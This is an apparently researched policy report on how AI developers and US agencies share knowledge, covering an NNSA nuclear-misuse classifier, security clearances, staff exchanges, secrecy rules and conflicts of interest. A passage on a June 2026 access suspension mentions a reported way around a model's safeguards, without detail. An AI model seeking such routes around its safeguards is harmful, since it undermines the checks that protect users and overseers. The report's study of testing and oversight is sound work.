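Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts. A weapons scientist who chose words carefully would be harder to catch.

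If the reason a question is dangerous is secret, NNSA can't put that question on a list for people without the right clearance, and more testing can't remove this limit of the method. Still, Anthropic got usable knowledge about nuclear weapons without seeing secret designs, and it promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The relationship broke down in early March 2026, after President Trump's order against Anthropic. NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on projects it funded that used the company's AI and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*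 (2026). Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

Judge Lin's injunction later that month restored the earlier position, and in August she ruled that the Energy Department's orders to stop using Anthropic's products were unlawful. Neither side appears to have announced whether the joint work resumed. Anthropic could keep running the classifier because it runs on the company's own systems. But a list of warning signs goes out of date, and only people with access to weapons secrets can identify which parts are outdated or missing.

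### Clearances and briefings

To get a security clearance, a company needs a government agency or an existing contractor to sponsor it, and investigators look for foreign influence over its owners and senior managers. Once the company and some of its staff have clearances, officials can tell those employees how foreign spies are trying to steal model weights, or show them how analysts use a model on a classified network.

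In January 2025, OpenAI agreed with the national laboratories that its researchers with security clearances would review proposed uses of AI in nuclear security and advise on safety. A month later, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. A developer can learn from such an event where its model misleads specialists, and it can share most of what it learns with the engineers who train the next version.

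Developers also receive information that requires no security clearance. The National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023, which works with companies and publishes advice on protecting AI systems. Every engineer at a developer can read this advice, but it leaves out the secret details that might show which protection matters most. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an AI information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass on warnings about threats.

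### Advisers and former officials

Developers also recruit people who already know how the government works. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety committee. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a national security advisory council whose members included a former acting defence secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and two former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board.

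Former officials can explain who has to approve a decision, which promises an agency can keep and what will offend a general. They can't share classified information with colleagues who lack clearances, and their knowledge goes out of date. They also help companies win contracts, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of their work is teaching and how much lobbying. Anthropic's council had existed for six months when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. The council may have improved the company's understanding of the Pentagon, but it couldn't make the two sides agree.

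In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created its own advisory body, an AI safety board whose members included Amodei, Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four current and former technology company leaders as part-time reserve officers. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. They were the first members of Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. All four became lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually reach after about 16 years. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology and recruiting technical staff.

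Each of the four was expected to serve about 120 hours a year. Their combined 480 hours equal 12 working weeks for one person, which is enough time to give some useful advice but not to learn how a brigade operates. There is little public evidence of results.

Palantir and OpenAI sell to the military, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Seven weeks after the ceremony, the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Nothing public suggests that Sankar's commission influenced the agreement. The Army said the new officers would stay out of work that could benefit their employers and would not share information with them. These restrictions are sensible, but they also mean that Meta and OpenAI aren't supposed to learn much from the arrangement. The executives may return with a better general sense of army life, but the engineers who decide what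 a model refuses get no specific information.

### Where universities bring the two sides together

The Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator has operated in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since 2019. The Air Force initially funded it at about $15 million a year. Each project brings together professors and students from the campus, engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified work, and serving members of the Air Force or Space Force, who explain the practical problem. The first ten projects involved about 140 people. Small groups of service members also come for fellowships of a few months.

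One project worked on navigation without GPS, which an enemy can jam. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly different from place to place, so an aircraft can work out its position by comparing its readings with a map. But the aircraft's own electrical systems drown out the signal. The researchers trained neural networks to remove this noise and published flight data so outsiders could work on the problem. In May 2023 they successfully demonstrated the method in real time on a C-17 transport aircraft, though this did not amount to adoption across the fleet. Another team developed software that proposes schedules for C-17 crews, designed to work with Puckboard, a scheduling tool squadrons already used.

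Bowne credits his colleagues at the accelerator with making him a better lawyer and teacher. Frontier developers don't run the programme's projects, so they benefit less directly, mainly from the published research and from hiring people who have worked with the Air Force.

In Hacking for Defense, a course that began at Stanford in 2016, students try to find out what an operator needs before they build anything. A military or intelligence office supplies a problem, and a team of four or five students works on it for a term. They interview about ten people a week, show them rough prototypes and change the plan when the answers are unexpected. By the end, many teams have spoken to more than 100 people.

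In the first class, a naval special warfare unit asked for sensors to monitor divers' health. The students learned from the divers that knowing their location underwater mattered more to them, so the team worked on navigation instead. A developer that read only the original request would have built the wrong product. Bowne found that AI firms also want this kind of contact, and prefer contracts that let them collaborate with the customer and revise their work as they go.

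The course has spread to more than 50 American universities, and several thousand students have taken it. Capella Space, which grew out of the first class, went on to sell radar satellite images to the US government. We can't infer from one successful company how many of the other projects the military adopted, and a student prototype still has to get through the ordinary buying process. The course may help developers most by producing graduates who have interviewed soldiers before they join a company.

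### Secrecy and foreign staff

Secure computers solve only part of the secrecy problem. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA 2026). Scientists can use commercial computing there, but a developer's uncleared engineers can't watch them work. The Energy Department also runs its own clearance system, so an engineer with a Pentagon clearance may need a second one to see the data.

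Foreign staff, who can rarely get clearances, face a higher barrier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cut off developers in India, and Fortune (2026) confirms that it also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company disabled both models for everyone.

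US export law can treat a foreigner's access to controlled technology inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such "deemed exports" can occur when a foreign employee uses a controlled model through an internal tool that sends it requests. A developer could therefore lose the help of the engineers best able to fix a security flaw when the government is most worried about it.

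The episode also shows how little information can pass between the two sides in an emergency. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It believed the problem was a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the alarm started with researchers at Amazon, its main cloud supplier. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, but allowed Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations. The government may have judged the problem more serious than Anthropic did, but without the evidence the company couldn't know what officials wanted it to fix.

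### Competition law and commercial secrets

Competition law makes developers careful about what they tell one another. Competitors are forbidden to agree on prices or divide up customers, and developers who meet to discuss safety could end up discussing release dates. In December 2024 the US competition authorities withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors and didn't replace it at the time. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

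Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were exchanging signs of Chinese attempts to copy their models, although uncertainty about competition law limited what they shared. The government could reduce that uncertainty through the Defense Production Act, which allows officials to supervise voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against competition claims. Such an agreement could cover information about stolen weights or dangerous prompts without letting the companies coordinate their prices.

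Commercial secrets are harder to deal with because the companies have good reasons to keep them. A rival could save months by learning which training method had failed, and an official who hears about the method may later work for that rival. The law punishes officials who leak trade secrets, and agencies can withhold them from public records requests, but lawsuits have already made AI contract documents and Anthropic's negotiating emails public.

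Being open with officials can also delay a product. AP reports that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers for a time, at the administration's request. The restriction may have been justified, but a company that volunteers an alarming test result could lose weeks of sales to a competitor that tested less thoroughly. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to wait until officials ask.

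## Which disagreements education can settle

Some disagreements between officials and developers are about facts, and a good test or explanation can settle them. Others would remain even if each side told the other everything it knew, because people can agree on the facts and still want different things.

### A small calculation

A simple rule is to use a model if its benefit is greater than the chance of failure multiplied by the loss a failure would cause. If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 50, the model is worth using as long as it fails less than 2 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 50). The numbers below are invented, and the benefit is 1 in every row.

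| Who decides | Chance of failure | Loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious developer | 5 per cent | 50 | 2.5 | Don't use it |
| A confident official | 1 per cent | 50 | 0.5 | Use it |
| A general | 2 per cent | 30 | 0.6 | Use it |
| A human rights lawyer | 2 per cent | 100 | 2 | Don't use it |

The developer and the official disagree about a fact, the model's failure rate. If they run 1,000 realistic trials together and count 30 failures, both have good reason to move their estimates towards 3 per cent, and at that rate neither should use the model. The general and the lawyer already agree on the failure rate but disagree about how bad a failure would be. More trials would make them surer of the rate without settling their disagreement.

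Better engineering can sometimes end a dispute like theirs. If the failure rate fell to 0.5 per cent, even the lawyer would expect a loss of only 0.5 and would use the model. They would still disagree about the harm, but that disagreement would no longer affect the decision.

Some factual disagreements are also very hard to settle. If a model completes n trials without failing, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2 per cent therefore takes about 150 trials without a failure. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 50, the acceptable rate would be 0.01 per cent, and the tester would need about 30,000 trials, each resembling a real battle. For the most dangerous uses, two honest people may keep disagreeing about a fact because running enough trials is impractical.

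### The reasons in the Anthropic case

Joint testing could have helped most with the dispute over reliability. Anthropic knew how Claude tended to fail, and the Pentagon knew the conditions in which it would use the model. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performed nor supervised the tests of Claude on military systems, and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. A joint test could have combined the military's scenarios with the failures that worried Anthropic's engineers. The two sides would have needed to agree on an acceptable failure rate beforehand, since otherwise each could have interpreted the result differently.

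Such a test might have settled whether Claude was good enough for a particular weapon in 2026, but it probably wouldn't have ended the argument about autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's reasons for its limits weren't all technical. The company told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

On surveillance, a government lawyer could have explained which data the Pentagon may buy and who has to approve a search. Amodei might have accepted the explanation and still refused, since his complaint was that the law allowed too much. A clear explanation might even have confirmed his fears. A smaller worry was that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. Testers could easily have checked this by giving the model narrow requests and counting how often it went beyond them.

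The argument over control of operations was partly a misunderstanding, since the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The two sides could have rehearsed an emergency and written down the exceptions in advance, so that no officer would need to phone the company. But Hegseth objected to any supplier holding a veto, and Anthropic would still have had to grant those exceptions. The calculation above leaves out this kind of disagreement, in which two people can agree on the benefit, the risk and the loss but each still insist on making the decision.

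Disagreements about trust provide the best evidence both for and against education's ability to settle disputes. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company "could have readily dispelled". Anthropic could probably have explained in a short briefing before the designation that it can't reach a model on a classified network.

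When the government dropped the mistaken claim in court, its lawyers wrote that access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" and defended the designation by pointing to future versions. The Pentagon had also been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the lawyers didn't claim that it had found any. The government kept the designation after correcting the error, and testing a current model can't prove that a company will act in good faith in the future.

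Amodei and Michael were in direct contact for three months, from 4 December to 4 March. This contact narrowed the dispute, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. The two restrictions that remained were the ones on which the company and the Pentagon wanted different things.

Personalities may have made this worse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the fight was partly due to the negotiators disliking each other, whereas Lin described their private exchanges as consistently respectful. Both can be true, since people who dislike each other are often polite. Other negotiators might have got further, but after 9 January any Pentagon negotiator was bound by Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

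### What testing and exchanges have changed

There is reasonable evidence that joint testing changes what engineers do. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute. A company has little reason to credit an outsider's finding unless it was useful. Neither document lists a vulnerability found by CAISI, although some of CAISI's work may be secret.

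Testing seems to have had less effect on political decisions. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government's order took it offline in June, and officials briefed the centre's director on what the model could do, but the results seem to have had little influence. Cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders were competing to persuade the president, and nobody was required to consider the testers' findings.

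Better evidence that teaching can change officials' decisions comes from outside AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Some mayors were told about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that their municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points, a substantial effect for an inexpensive lesson. But the mayors presumably wanted the tax revenue already and lacked only the knowledge of how to get it, so the result is weak evidence about officials who want something different from their teachers.

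Most of the published evidence on staff exchanges consists of participant numbers or participants' opinions of the experience. SkillBridge, a Pentagon programme, lets service members spend their last months in uniform working for a civilian employer. GAO's *Transition to Civilian Life* (2024) reports that almost 12,000 people took part in half a year. Congress had also asked how many received full-time job offers afterwards, but GAO found that the data did not exist for all the services, or that the services had tracked it inconsistently. Job offers are among the easiest outcomes to record, much easier than whether someone makes better decisions.

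The Pentagon's exchange with private firms is closer to what AI policy needs, but the evidence for it is no better. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old version of the exchange a "high-risk career move" and says recent changes in the law "should encourage greater participation". This is a forecast of how many people will join, not what they will learn. Two civilian Navy employees told the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, that professional development was the main benefit of their six months away. They may well be right, but their accounts don't show whether the Navy gained from the exchange.

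The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) examined several federal exchanges and concluded that they can strengthen agencies, but only with careful planning and a good deal of management effort. It also said that agencies needed more practical experience with exchanges.

Retention is a poor measure of success here. Under the rules in 2021, a Pentagon employee who went on an exchange had to stay in government for twice the length of the exchange or repay its cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021). Someone who spent six months at a company had to serve another year or repay, so being there a year later was no evidence that the exchange had worked. Ryseff (2020), in *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge*, questions whether the Pentagon should want long careers from technical staff, since leading technology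 companies do well although their typical employee stays less than three years. Ryseff bases this on experience, including 13 years as a software engineer before joining RAND, and does not test the idea. The argument also fits back-office software better than classified systems, which newcomers can't work on until they have clearances.

The government could get better evidence at little cost. Far more people have shown interest in the US Tech Force than it has places for, so the personnel office could choose by lottery among equally qualified applicants. Researchers could then compare those selected with those who lost the lottery. Exchange programs for existing officials could also use lotteries, and researchers could compare the contracts that participants and non-participants later wrote.

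### Conflicts of interest

People who move between government and industry bring loyalties and hopes with them as well as knowledge. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, admitted in 2004 that she had agreed to pay Boeing more for refuelling tankers than she thought appropriate. She called the price a "parting gift". She was hoping for a job at Boeing, which she later got, and she went to prison for nine months.

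Most officials don't behave like Druyun, and the wider evidence is mixed. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that, in general, those with good prospects in private practice enforced the law more aggressively. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. An official who tests AI models might also impress developers by finding serious flaws. But an official who negotiates prices has more opportunity to please developers by accepting higher prices.

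Executives who advise the government can help their companies without mentioning them. Even if the executives in Detachment 201 follow the Army's restrictions, a general recommendation to adopt AI faster, or to license software instead of building it, would help every supplier, including the adviser's own company. Ordinary recusal, which means stepping aside from a particular decision, does little to address advice this broad.

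Former researchers and non-profit staff can raise similar questions. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser in the Biden White House, hired staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The newspaper says the staff later promoted policies that Anthropic supported, and that some people consider the arrangement a conflict of interest. The connection to the company is indirect, and people who worry about AI risks may support the same policies without a financial motive. But an outsider can't easily tell shared beliefs from a funder's influence, so agencies should disclose who is paying.

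Universities face a similar problem when companies pay for research. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. AI research may differ, but a laboratory that needs a developer's computing credits has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

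### Safeguards and their limits

US criminal law bars officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Procurement law also forbids some officials who handled contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year afterward. These rules deter abuse but don't always prevent it, as the Druyun case showed.

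The government can also waive its own ethics rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI under waivers that let him work on matters affecting investments he still held. He has denied any conflict of interest. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he later left to join the president's council of science advisers.

Strict rules also keep useful people away. Recruits may have to sell their shares in AI companies, and the paper on surge capacity, also from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that restrictions on later work could last longer than a short government posting. An expert who keeps the shares and steps aside from decisions about the company may be of little use, because there are so few developers. A former Google engineer who did this, for example, couldn't work on models from one of the Pentagon's main suppliers.

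In April 2026 the government removed an expert, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within four days of the Commerce Department picking him to lead CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that this happened after the White House realised where he had worked. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The *Post*'s account makes it unlikely that the White House had backed Burns knowing his background.

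Neither explanation includes a claim that Burns favoured Anthropic. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so the government had no general objection to people from AI companies. The most likely explanation is the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Experts at other developers may conclude that they could lose a government job over a dispute they have no part in.

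Using several suppliers limits the damage if an official favours one of them, because the others can complain and offer a better price. It doesn't help when all the suppliers want the same thing, such as larger AI budgets or weaker testing rules. Disclosure helps outsiders notice these shared interests, though secret contracts and clearances restrict what they can see.

Joint tests need a referee both sides trust. In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) called the government's testing team a "trusted resource" for leading American developers. By November the team's staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer in a dispute with the White House would have reason to doubt a bad result from the team. A university or one of the federally funded research centres that Liu favours could run the test instead, as long as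 neither side could stop it from reporting the result.
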